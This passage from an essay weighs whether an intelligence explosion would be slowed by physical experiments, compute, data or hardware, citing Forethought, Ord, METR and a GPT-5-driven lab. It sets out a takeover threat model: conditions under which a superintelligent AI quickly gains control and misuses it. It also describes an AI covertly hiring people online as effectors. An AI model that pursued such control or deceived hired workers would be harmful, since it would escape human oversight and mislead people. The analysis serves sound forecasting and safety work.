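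In the model, an agent chooses one hypothesis at a time from a pool. A fraction *r* of the pool is productive, which means that confirming one of those hypotheses would improve the agent's capabilities. Intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β the agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability *r*. Its chance of a productive test is therefore β + (1 − β)*r*. When every test takes equally long, an agent with intelligence β₁ makes progress faster than one with β₂ by the factor

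M = [β₁ + (1 − β₁)*r*] / [β₂ + (1 − β₂)*r*].

Luuk labels β₁ = 0.9 superintelligent and β₂ = 0.1 regular. With these values, M is 0.91 / 0.19, or about 4.8, if one hypothesis in ten is productive, and 0.901 / 0.109, or about 8.3, if one in a hundred is. As productive hypotheses become rarer, M approaches but never exceeds β₁/β₂, which is 9 here.

This ceiling exists because better choices save only the tests that a worse chooser would have wasted. If a scientist's tests succeed one time in ten, a perfect chooser can cut the number of tests by at most a factor of ten. Chollet has more recently expressed a view consistent with this. Alex Towell, who disagrees with him, quotes him in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* as saying that raising intelligence is like making a ball rounder, so that improvements become marginal once it is nearly a sphere. In Luuk's simulations an agent with β =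 1 finishes only 2 to 12 per cent faster than one with β = 0.9.

But the figure of 9 depends entirely on the regular agent's β, and nobody has measured β for a human scientist. Luuk also tries values of 0.009 and 0.0009, which raise the ceiling to 100 and 1,000. The model leaves out the time spent thinking. If an AI took a minute to design an experiment that would take a person a month, the model would not count the time saved, although speed of thought is the advantage that Chalmers and others rely on most. M is therefore a poor estimate of how much faster an AI would do research.

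The more important result is the minimum time an agent needs to make all the gains it can find. Luuk simulated agents with 100 potentially useful hypotheses, ten of them already confirmed, mixed with 900 that lead nowhere. Some hypotheses become testable only after the agent has confirmed others, and the value of confirming one depends on which others the agent has accepted. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital setting and 100 in the physical one. Averaged over 100 runs, an agent that chose its tests perfectly needed 9.4 units to make all these gains in the digital setting and 902 in the physical one.

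Dividing the total time by the length of a test gives about nine tests in each case, so the result mostly reflects the hundredfold difference in test length that Luuk built into the simulation. The physical setting also has more interaction between hypotheses, which complicates the comparison a little. Still, the simulation illustrates that even an agent with perfect judgement needs at least as much time as the number of necessary tests multiplied by the time each one takes.

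How slow that is depends on the length of a unit. If a unit is an hour, each physical test takes about four days and the perfect chooser finishes in 38 days. If it is a day, each test takes more than three months and the work takes about two and a half years. Both totals are far short of the decades in the build-time premise. Waiting alone would take decades only if the tests were very long or if many had to run in sequence, each depending on the last, such as 15 two-year trials in a row.

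### Whether cleverer experimenters find faster experiments

The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel had answered this kind of argument 15 years earlier, in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011). They consider a rise from human-level intelligence to roughly a thousand times that level. They accept that some experiments may resist all attempts to hurry them, just as nine pregnant women can't produce a baby in one month, but they think nobody can say in advance which experiments those are. An engineer who wants to study how chips form may seem to have to wait for a silicon crystal to grow, but a cleverer one might design a tiny experiment that yields the same information sooner.

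Their main argument is that research today is short of talented scientists, and it seems unlikely that it has also reached the greatest speed at which anyone could do experiments, because two separate limits would have had to arrive at the same moment. If the number of scientists doubled, they argue, some would surely find faster methods. They add that companies complain about the cost and scarcity of research staff, not about how slowly experiments run.

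Arguments that it would be surprising for both limits to apply at once assume that the limits are unrelated, but in a laboratory they are related. A manager with a fixed budget hires scientists until another one would add less than the same money spent on equipment and tests. At that point the laboratory is short of both, which is not a coincidence. The remark about complaints is also weak, because drug companies do complain about the length of clinical trials. A paper by Luuk, who works for Pfizer, lists days to weeks for making a compound, weeks to months for toxicity tests and years for trials.

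This criticism doesn't refute the prediction that more talent would find faster methods. The Human Genome Project took 13 years to sequence the human genome, and a machine can now read a person's genome in about a day. Almost all of that saving came from better methods, because no property of DNA requires slow reading. But such cases don't show how much time better methods can save. Current methods may be much slower than the fastest possible ones without being a thousand times slower.

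Loosemore and Goertzel acknowledge that the matter is uncertain. They suggest that an AI at a thousand times the human level might deliver a thousand years of new science in one year, provided that the speed of physical experiments does not become a significant factor within that range, but Kelly says it would.

Luuk assumes the opposite, that the time per test stays the same however intelligent the agent is, and calls this his model's "strongest structural commitment". He argues that a new experimental method is itself a hypothesis. Someone has to develop it, calibrate it and compare its results with those of a trusted method, which takes time. He concedes that tests could be much faster once the new method is established, and that his simulation leaves this out.

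A small calculation shows how much it leaves out. Suppose the agent in the physical setting first spends 100 units confirming a method that makes tests ten times as fast, and then does its nine necessary tests at 10 units each. It finishes in 190 units, where Luuk's perfect chooser took 902, even though the new method has paid the full price that he demands. His argument then guarantees a delay of at least one slow test, and anything beyond that depends on how often an experimenter can find a short cut. (A single experiment can also bear on several hypotheses at once, while each test in the model settles one.)

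Shortcuts are easier to find when the delay comes from the method, as it did with DNA, than when it comes from the thing being studied. To learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks over ten years, researchers can wait ten years or measure something else that changes sooner. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were a known warning sign of death. A large trial found in 1989 that two of these drugs made patients more likely to die. A quick substitute like this can't be trusted until someone has compared it with the slow outcome. But the comparison doesn't always require a new wait, since hospitals already have records of what happened to millions of patients over decades. An AI might be able to find better substitutes in those records.

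### When existing findings are enough

Scientific papers can contain unused results too. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson found papers reporting that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others reporting that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, tend to have unusually viscous blood. He suggested fish oil as a treatment without doing his own experiment. An AI that had read every paper could look for many more such connections, but doctors would still have to try each suggested treatment on patients.

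Luuk allows for such cases in a chain of six conditions describing how a superintelligent AI could quickly cause a catastrophe. He defines "quickly" as within minutes to a couple of weeks, and "slowly" as over months to years.

- **T1:** A superintelligent agent exists.
- **T2:** It already has the knowledge it needs (T2a), or it doesn't (T2b).
- **T3:** If it lacks the knowledge, it acquires it quickly (T3a) or slowly (T3b).
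- **T4:** It turns its knowledge into control over something catastrophic, either quickly (T4a) or slowly (T4b). Control means the actions it can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical access.
- **T5:** Knowledge and control together make it competent to cause the catastrophe.
- **T6:** It misuses this competence quickly (T6a), eventually (T6b) or never (T6c).

A fast catastrophe follows if T1, T4a, T5 and T6a all hold and the agent either starts with enough knowledge (T2a) or gets it quickly (T3a). The experimental bottleneck counts only against T3a. If the published literature already contains what the agent needs, as in T2a, the agent doesn't have to wait for experiments. Luuk also notes that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so blocking this route to a fast catastrophe would not rule out every other route.

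Luuk puts more hope in T4, where people can create delays on purpose. In the digital setting, he made ten important hypotheses take 20 times as long to test, to represent rules such as requiring two officials to approve an action. The superintelligent agent's time rose from 10.5 units to 51.5, and the regular agent's from 90 to 146. The rules slowed the better agent proportionally more because it had wasted so little time before. But he fixed the length of each delay in advance, as he did with the experiments, and a real AI might talk an official into approving quickly. Luuk answers that good institutions don't let any one official give approval.

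The first condition assumes that a superintelligent agent already exists, so the argument addresses how fast such an agent could learn and act, but not how fast AI could reach that level. Much of the work of improving AI is testing programs on computers, and Luuk agrees that the bottleneck is weaker where tests run at digital speed.

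## The case that an explosion can run in software alone

An AI system is a program, and the people who improve it do most of their experiments on computers. A researcher with an idea for a better training method writes the code, trains a small model and measures its score on a test, without waiting for cells to divide or for a workshop to build an instrument. Some people expect a software-only explosion mainly because AI systems that took over this work could repeat Good's loop many times without new sensors or effectors.

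### Experiments inside a data centre

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, a news site, 82 successive improvements have made the training 33 times as fast, an average gain of a little over 4 per cent each. Contestants made these improvements by changing code and timing the result. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each 1 per cent gain took roughly 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. An AI that had equally good ideas and tested them faster would need electricity and working chips, but it wouldn't need new data from sensors or laboratories.

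This answers Heylighen's complaint about simulations well, at least for AI research, because a training run in a data centre is a real experiment, not a simulation of one. Its result can surprise everyone, and it is a new observation of what the researchers want to improve. So a machine could keep learning about machine learning without leaving the data centre.

AI software also seems to have a lot of room to become more efficient. The research organisation Forethought estimates in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a person learns with about 10²⁴ computing operations, and that the first AI to match top human experts might need 10²⁹, or 100,000 times as many. This comparison leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain before birth. Forethought guesses that software could eventually become about a trillion times as efficient, but is very uncertain about that number.

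AI companies already delegate part of their research to AI agents. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its *Technical primer* of November 2026 that these agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and that in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

### Three feedback loops

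Software is only one of the things AI could improve. Forethought separates three feedback loops, with very different amounts of physical work in each.

| Loop | What AI takes over | Physical work in each cycle | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI companies | Running existing chips | About 3 months to train a new model, less for fine-tuning | About 50% |
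| Chip technology | Research and design at chip companies | Testing hardware, adapting factories, printing new chips | Many months | About 65% |
| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work | Nearly everything | Years to build a factory | About 80% |

Forethought counts chip technology as virtual because it includes only the thinking, but notes that hardware experiments have to happen in the physical world. A chip design is of no use until a factory makes the chip. So only the software loop can repeat without anyone making new equipment.

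The probabilities rise as the loops get slower. Twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many factories, so the production loop can keep going even if good ideas run out, while the software loop depends entirely on new ideas. Forethought thinks the loops would probably start in the order of the table, each adding to the ones before it, and estimates about a 90 per cent chance that all three together would accelerate. It calls these figures very rough, and they leave out regulation and war. A software explosion could also end after a thousandfold gain in efficiency, leaving further progress to the slower loops.

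### When progress speeds up and when it fades

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that this kind of feedback has existed for decades in chip design, where better chips run better design tools. Whether such feedback leads to an explosion depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

According to Forethought, progress accelerates if each doubling of research input more than doubles software efficiency. Software that is twice as efficient does the same job with half the computation. If a company's researchers are all AIs, doubling efficiency therefore lets it run twice as many of them on the same chips.

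Suppose each doubling of total research effort brings two doublings of efficiency. Each new doubling of efficiency then takes about 1.4 times as much work as the one before, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes only 0.7 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the next three take 4.2, 3.0 and 2.1 months. If each doubling of effort instead brings only half a doubling of efficiency, each new doubling takes four times as much work as the last, so even twice as many researchers need twice as long. The doublings then take 6, 12, 24 and 48 months, so the software keeps improving but there is no explosion.

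In general, if a doubling of effort brings *r* doublings of efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. With a first doubling of six months, a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) takes:

| *r* | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Second doubling | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7 times | 17 months | 9,000 years |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12 months | 510 years |
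| 1 | 2 times | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 5.3 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 4.2 months | 1.7 years |
| 3.6 | 1.2 times | 3.6 months | 1.3 years |

Forethought's central estimate of *r* is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range allows for either a thousandfold gain in 15 months or one that takes longer than recorded history. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done, although large teams often duplicate each other's work.

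The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that good ideas become harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones. Drug approvals per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014.

But the chip example can also support the other side. If chip capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over that period, while research effort rose about eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. That makes *r* about 5. Forethought gets a similar figure from the history of hardware, though it expects a lower one for thinking alone. If the chips themselves had been doing the research, progress would have accelerated even though ideas became eighteen times harder to find.

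Thorstad has a stronger argument when he says that the growth must last while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude, since rapid growth can slow down. A well-known model from 1960 extrapolated the growth of world population and predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

Greater efficiency also differs from greater intelligence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, under the standard model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models. That seems wrong, and if it is, a thousand times as many mediocre AI researchers may be worth much less than the table implies. The table could also understate the effect, since an AI could spend some of its effort on becoming more intelligent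 instead of only more efficient.

### How long each cycle takes

In the table's *r* = 2 row, the tenth doubling takes about eight days, but training a new model takes about three months. In the table, the researchers can use every gain immediately. In practice, smaller improvements can arrive between models, but many gains have to wait for the next one.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the time needed to complete one cycle of improvement the generation time. Many earlier models used equations in which improvements feed back continuously, so capability reaches infinity by a definite date when *r* is above 1. Ord shows that this can't happen if the generation time has a minimum, however large the gains become, because only a finite number of cycles fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

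For speed to reach infinity in a finite time, the improvement cycles must shrink fast enough that their total length is finite. In a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AIs that do research speed up the computers they run on. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the cycles shrank more slowly, to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the first one's length, their total would have no limit, and speed would never reach infinity.

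Hardly anyone expects a real machine to become infinitely capable, but this point is still useful because it directs attention to what sets the minimum cycle length. Ord's examples of cycles range from seconds, for an AI rewriting the program that surrounds a model, to decades, for inventing a successor to the machines that print today's chips. The shortest cycles affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so their gains would probably run out soon unless the slower parts improved too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that the length of the development cycle becomes a limiting factor once research goes fast enough.

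Ord thinks an explosion might go through several phases. Automation would first cut the generation time from human speed towards machine speed, and growth would accelerate. The generation time would then stop falling, and capability would grow at a steady, much higher percentage rate until it neared some ceiling. Progress could still be very fast with a fixed generation time. If each cycle took three months, successive gains of 2, 4, 8 and 16 times would make a system 1,024 times as efficient within a year. Ord also notes that research running ten times as fast would produce a decade of progress every year, even if the shape of the curve didn't change.

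### Whether computing power runs short

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. If a company had a million excellent AI researchers but only enough chips for ten large experiments a month, most of the researchers might be waiting to run one.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how serious this is by estimating the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour, which describes how readily a company swaps one for the other when their relative price changes. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for scarce chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour soon achieves very little. An explosion would then require good ideas to become easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers alone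 could then have set off an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From this they estimated an elasticity of substitution between computing and labour of 2.58, which favours an explosion. But the largest models had grown too, and a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the models it is meant to improve. When they instead counted how many of these near-frontier experiments a company could afford, their estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

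The study can't settle which version is right. It has only 27 data points, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company in every year spent a third as much computing on research as on training its main models. They took that ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used nine times as much computing as the final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would have little effect on the results, but both could be wrong if the ratio changed a lot over the decade.

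Defenders of the software-only case reply that better researchers can learn more from small experiments. That is surely true up to a point, but some improvements help only large models. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that algorithms for the first stage of training have improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones.

Tom Davidson, a leading defender of the software-only case, concedes that this objection has force in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He writes that if algorithms would have improved only half as fast without ever-larger training runs, *r* would be half as large, which "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". Halving *r* from 1.2 to 0.6 increases the time needed for ten doublings from three years to about 86.

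This seems to be the most serious objection to a software-only explosion. It would bring back a physical delay, because AI would have to wait for more chips and eventually more chip factories. But this delay is unrelated to Heylighen's reason for expecting one. A new chip factory gives an AI no additional sensors or effectors, so growth could be slow even if the bandwidth premise were false.

### Whether data runs short

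The objection closest to Heylighen's own is that AI will run out of things to learn from. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, gives the sceptics' case. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues that AI research consists of many skills that people learn from experience, such as designing experiments, judging which ideas are promising and running enormous computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has done yet. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice tasks that AI companies use to train their models, says the work depends heavily on scarce human experts and that anyone who rushes it will "just produce slop".

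Davidson accepts much of Reed's argument as it applies to the period before an explosion. AI companies have plenty of code to train on, but far fewer records of good scientific judgement. If skills learned on one task continue to transfer poorly to others, the companies may have to collect data for most of the separate jobs within AI research, which could cause a significant delay. He disagrees with Reed about what happens once AI can do the research as well as people can.

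Past progress relied on training sets that grew exponentially, and the supply of good human writing is limited, so a shortage of data might hold back an explosion in software alone. Davidson replies that better software means getting the same ability from less computation and less data, so a forecast of better software doesn't require training sets to grow. Researchers can also reuse the same data across experiments. This reply works for the quantity of data, but Davidson admits that much of what researchers have measured as better software may have been better data.

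Training data will probably get harder to improve. Companies now filter out bad text, pay experts to record how they work and turn existing programs into practice tasks. These methods all rely on skills that people already have, so an AI that had surpassed people would have to make better examples than any that exist. It could do so by thinking about a problem for a long time and then training its successor to reach the answer quickly. It could also set itself hard problems and keep only the solutions that pass a check. This works well in mathematics and programming, but it is much harder to check whether a research plan showed good judgement.

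Davidson calls his remaining worry a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the transformer, the design behind current language models, from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that people wrote. If an AI invented a replacement, it would start with no such material. A few AI-written papers wouldn't be enough, since current systems need far more examples than people do. An AI might therefore fall behind human researchers on methods it invented, even if it equaled them on existing ones. Reed similarly predicts that automated researchers will be worst at finding new paradigms. Davidson expects companies to cope by having AI write large amounts of teaching material or by making training less dependent on examples, but he agrees that either would take time.

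Davidson argues that data problems slow an explosion without stopping it from accelerating. If every step takes 50 per cent longer, each can still be shorter than the one before, and ten doublings at *r* = 1.2 take 4.7 years instead of 3.1. This arithmetic assumes that the slowdown factor stays constant. At *r* = 1.2 each doubling is only about 11 per cent shorter than the last, so a slowdown factor that grew by about 12 per cent with every doubling would cancel the acceleration. Nobody knows whether good training data would become steadily harder to make as systems moved further beyond anything people could check. Davidson says he would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion, but he has no measurement to support that judgement.

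### Measurements so far

By 2026 AI companies could measure part of the software loop in their own research. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its systems in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This share does not measure how fast research is progressing, because an assistant could write most of the code and still leave people with the decisions that take most of the time.

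Anthropic has defined a more useful threshold. According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company will count progress as dramatically accelerated when overall capabilities improve twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

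On 5 November METR published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after examining the company's internal data for 11 weeks. Its main evidence was the scores of Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones, on a combined index of tests. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

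The figure of 1.9 is uncertain. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it varies from 1.1 to 2.9 with the method of analysis and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The tests mostly have clear answers. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the figure of 80 per cent.

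Staff estimates were far higher. In informal polls, employees who used the newest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People answered them quickly, and a programmer who finishes a task in a twelfth of the time may still have to wait for an experiment or a colleague. AI also still worked mainly as an assistant. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. In a separate test on the NanoGPT speedrun, METR gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 to beat a record from March 2026, and they made only small improvements.

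Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. In its IPO filing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Even a true doubling of speed wouldn't show that an explosion had begun, because AI might give research a large boost that doesn't compound. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the loop directly, from how much more productive AI research becomes when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. They calculated that progress could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power if each point raised productivity by about 15 per cent. Since the launch of coding agents, each point has raised it by around 9 per cent, which makes the loop about three-fifths as strong as it would have to be, though they think it is getting stronger. They published in September,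 before METR's assessment, and they call the calculation rough. It also depends on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which METR's treatment of the staff polls gives reason to distrust.

METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it said it wasn't confident of this. But Anthropic was adding computing power throughout the period. Although METR ruled out *faster* growth in computing power as the cause of the acceleration, steady growth may still have been essential to it. No company has yet tried to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, so the weakest point of the software-only case remains untested.

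### What a software explosion would deliver

If a data centre full of AI researchers produced systems a thousand times as good at AI research, those systems might still be no better at fixing a boiler. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to accelerate. They suggest that progress might be fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming. Ord adds that some measures of ability can rise sharply while important skills don't improve, because the training data contain little of the knowledge that people never put into words.

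Davidson agrees that the AI produced by an explosion wouldn't know the details of most jobs, but he expects it to have invented a much better way of learning. He thinks such methods carry over from one field to another even when particular skills don't. A program trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero mastered both games by the same method. Engineers designed the transformer for text and later used it for images, sound and robot control. If the new method let the AI learn as efficiently as a person, the AI would need only about as much experience of a job as a human trainee does.

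An AI that transfers a method to a new field still has something to learn from that field. Transformer quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects AI to need enormous numbers of expert examples in every skill. It also cites a study of self-driving cars by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours, but self-driving cars have taken decades, partly because engineers can't let a car learn by crashing. A car that learned more efficiently would crash less often, but it would still need permission to drive on the road.

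To supply the missing experience, Davidson suggests having a thousand workers in each job record their screens and wear head cameras, which would give the AI about 300 years of experience in four months. He guesses that in competitive industries AI could then learn to do most work within a year of the explosion. The cameras already exist, but employers would also have to hand over the recordings, and many companies now buy AI services only if the supplier promises never to train on their data.

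## The case that people and networked machines already supply senses and hands

Head cameras on a thousand workers would serve as sensors for an AI without anyone having to invent anything. People who reject the premise that an AI would need new hardware think the same is true of most of the senses and hands it would need.

This objection starts from Heylighen's own claim, in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, that everyone who connects to the web adds input, output and control to the Global Brain. Someone who photographs a broken pump and asks what to do about it supplies input, and supplies output by tightening the valve that a reply recommends. An AI that joins this network can receive the photograph and send the reply, but control is harder to get. The person can ignore the advice, so the AI can act through them only while they agree.

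### What is already connected

The world had more than 7.4 billion smartphone contracts at the end of 2025, 3.9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Smartphone market* (2026) by the Swiss telecoms regulator ComCom, which uses figures from the equipment maker Ericsson. Some people have two contracts, so there are fewer owners than contracts, but even half that number would mean more than 3.7 billion phones. A typical smartphone has at least two cameras, a microphone, a satellite positioning receiver and a motion sensor.

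Other machines use the same networks. Ericsson (2026) expects nearly 8 billion mobile connections for "internet of things" devices, such as electricity meters and vehicle trackers, by the end of 2031. That figure excludes the many security cameras and factory instruments that use cables or Wi-Fi. More than ten thousand working satellites orbit the Earth, though most relay communications and a minority take pictures.

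If one smartphone in a thousand sent video to an AI at a million bits per second, enough for a modest picture, 7.4 million phones would send a total of 7.4 trillion bits per second. By a common estimate, a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits per second, so the AI would receive roughly as much as 370,000 people take in through both eyes. The two kinds of bit aren't strictly comparable, but if a hundredfold gain in intelligence needs a hundred times one person's bandwidth, these phones would supply more than three thousand times that amount.

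Phone companies designed mobile networks mainly to send data to phones, so carrying that much video in the other direction might strain them. But TelecomTV's *Ericsson Mobility Report* (2026) says that for many operators, traffic from devices to the network is already growing faster than traffic to devices.

Counting bits is misleading because most of them would be useless. Seven million videos of kitchens and car parks would teach an AI very little about how a new drug affects the liver. Learning that requires particular instruments, which are much scarcer than phones and often have a queue of users. So the new-hardware premise looks false as a claim about information in general, though it could still be true of the information needed for a particular discovery.

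An AI could find effectors fairly easily, because people will do many things for money. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 6,923 people for online conversations at about £12 an hour through Prolific, a website where researchers pay strangers to take part in studies. An AI with money and an account on a similar site could hire people to photograph a building or collect a parcel, and they might never learn that their employer was an AI.

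### Workers with cameras and earpieces

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes how AI might use human workers on a much larger scale. It forecasts three stages of rapid growth in physical production, starting with "AI-directed human labour", followed by robot factories and eventually very small self-copying machines. In the first stage, workers would wear phones or other devices with cameras and microphones, and the AI would watch each worker and give advice during the work.

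An AI watching through a camera could guide an apprentice electrician through work on a fuse box she has never seen before. It would recognise the model, tell her which wire to test first and notice if she reached for the wrong one. It might also find a better order for the steps by comparing her work with thousands of similar jobs. On a large building site, it could follow every crew at once and change the plan when one fell behind. This requires smarter AI and ordinary cameras, so Forethought expects it to come before robots that can do the electrician's job.

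Forethought estimates that such direction could raise physical output about tenfold:

| Source of the gain | Increase | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average |
| Better-run organisations | About 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | About 2 times | People whose office jobs AI has taken move to physical work |
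| All three together | About 10 times | The factors multiply to 12, rounded down |

Forethought calls the piece a rough research note, and the second factor looks particularly doubtful. A firm may be three times as productive as its rivals because it has newer machines or a valuable patent, and better planning wouldn't give the rivals those advantages. The first two factors probably also overlap, since one way to run a good firm is to hire good workers. If those two factors were 1.5 each and the factor for extra workers were 2, the total gain would be 4.5 times.

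The calculation also assumes that materials and machines keep up with the workers. A bricklayer with perfect instructions can't lay bricks that haven't arrived. AI might improve the brickworks too, but each improvement has to spread through the supply chain before anyone can build ten times as many houses.

Even so, a quick tenfold gain would be extraordinary, since an economy growing by 3 per cent a year takes about 78 years to become ten times as large. Some of the extra output could be laboratory equipment, which would weaken the build-time premise too. But the gain would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. An explosion that needed a hundredfold or thousandfold increase in physical work would still have to wait for robots.

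### GPT-5 in an automated laboratory

In some laboratories, machines already do most of the handling. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotech company, had the LLM GPT-5 design experiments for Ginkgo's robots to carry out, as Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. The aim was to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. In this process, chemists make a protein without living cells, by adding DNA and other ingredients to the contents of broken-up bacteria. The best amount of one ingredient depends on the amounts of the others, so there are far too many possible mixtures to test.

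GPT-5 designed one plastic plate at a time, each with 384 small wells. A plate had room for 78 different mixtures in four copies each, plus samples for comparison. A program checked that the design was physically possible. Robot arms then carried the plate between instruments that added the liquids, usually kept the plate warm for about 20 hours, and measured how much fluorescent protein each mixture had made by how brightly it glowed. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on what might explain them, and designed the next round of plates.

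In six months the system tested 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates and produced almost 150,000 data points. The cheapest mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698, and yielded 27 per cent more protein per litre. Of the 480 plates in the main rounds, only two had fundamental design errors. On one of them, a unit conversion mistake left every well with only two sugars, so no protein formed.

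People still did important work. Ginkgo's staff loaded the chemicals and wrote the programs that ran the instruments. When copies of the same mixture gave very different results in the first round, staff changed the stock solutions so the machines could measure them out more accurately. They also bought ingredients GPT-5 had suggested, though they couldn't find a seller for most of the enzymes it suggested.

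This makes it hard to say how much of the saving came from GPT-5. Performance jumped in the fourth round, but by then the staff had improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. They had also given GPT-5 internet access and the paper that reported the previous record. Smith and colleagues don't compare GPT-5 with human scientists or an ordinary optimisation program using the same robots. The result was also fairly narrow. When they used one of the best mixtures to make twelve other proteins, only six appeared in amounts large enough to see in a standard test. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the results measurable but the limitations significant, which seems fair.

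The project's timing bears on Kelly's argument that experiments set the pace. OpenAI writes that iteration is the bottleneck in much of life science, and that autonomous laboratories exist to remove it. The six rounds of reactions took 20 hours each, or five days in total, which is less than 3 per cent of the project's six months. A laboratory with more machines and better-prepared ingredients might therefore have finished much sooner, and the last three rounds did take only two months. But if each round had been a two-year clinical trial instead of an overnight reaction, faster robots would have saved hardly any time.

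### Skill, permission and refusal

Most laboratories have few robots, so an AI that wanted to use a laboratory would have to instruct people. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI advice helps novices in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks, such as growing human cells and assembling DNA. Together the tasks modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. All participants could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading LLMs of mid-2025.

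Only four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 per cent with LLMs and 12 per cent without.

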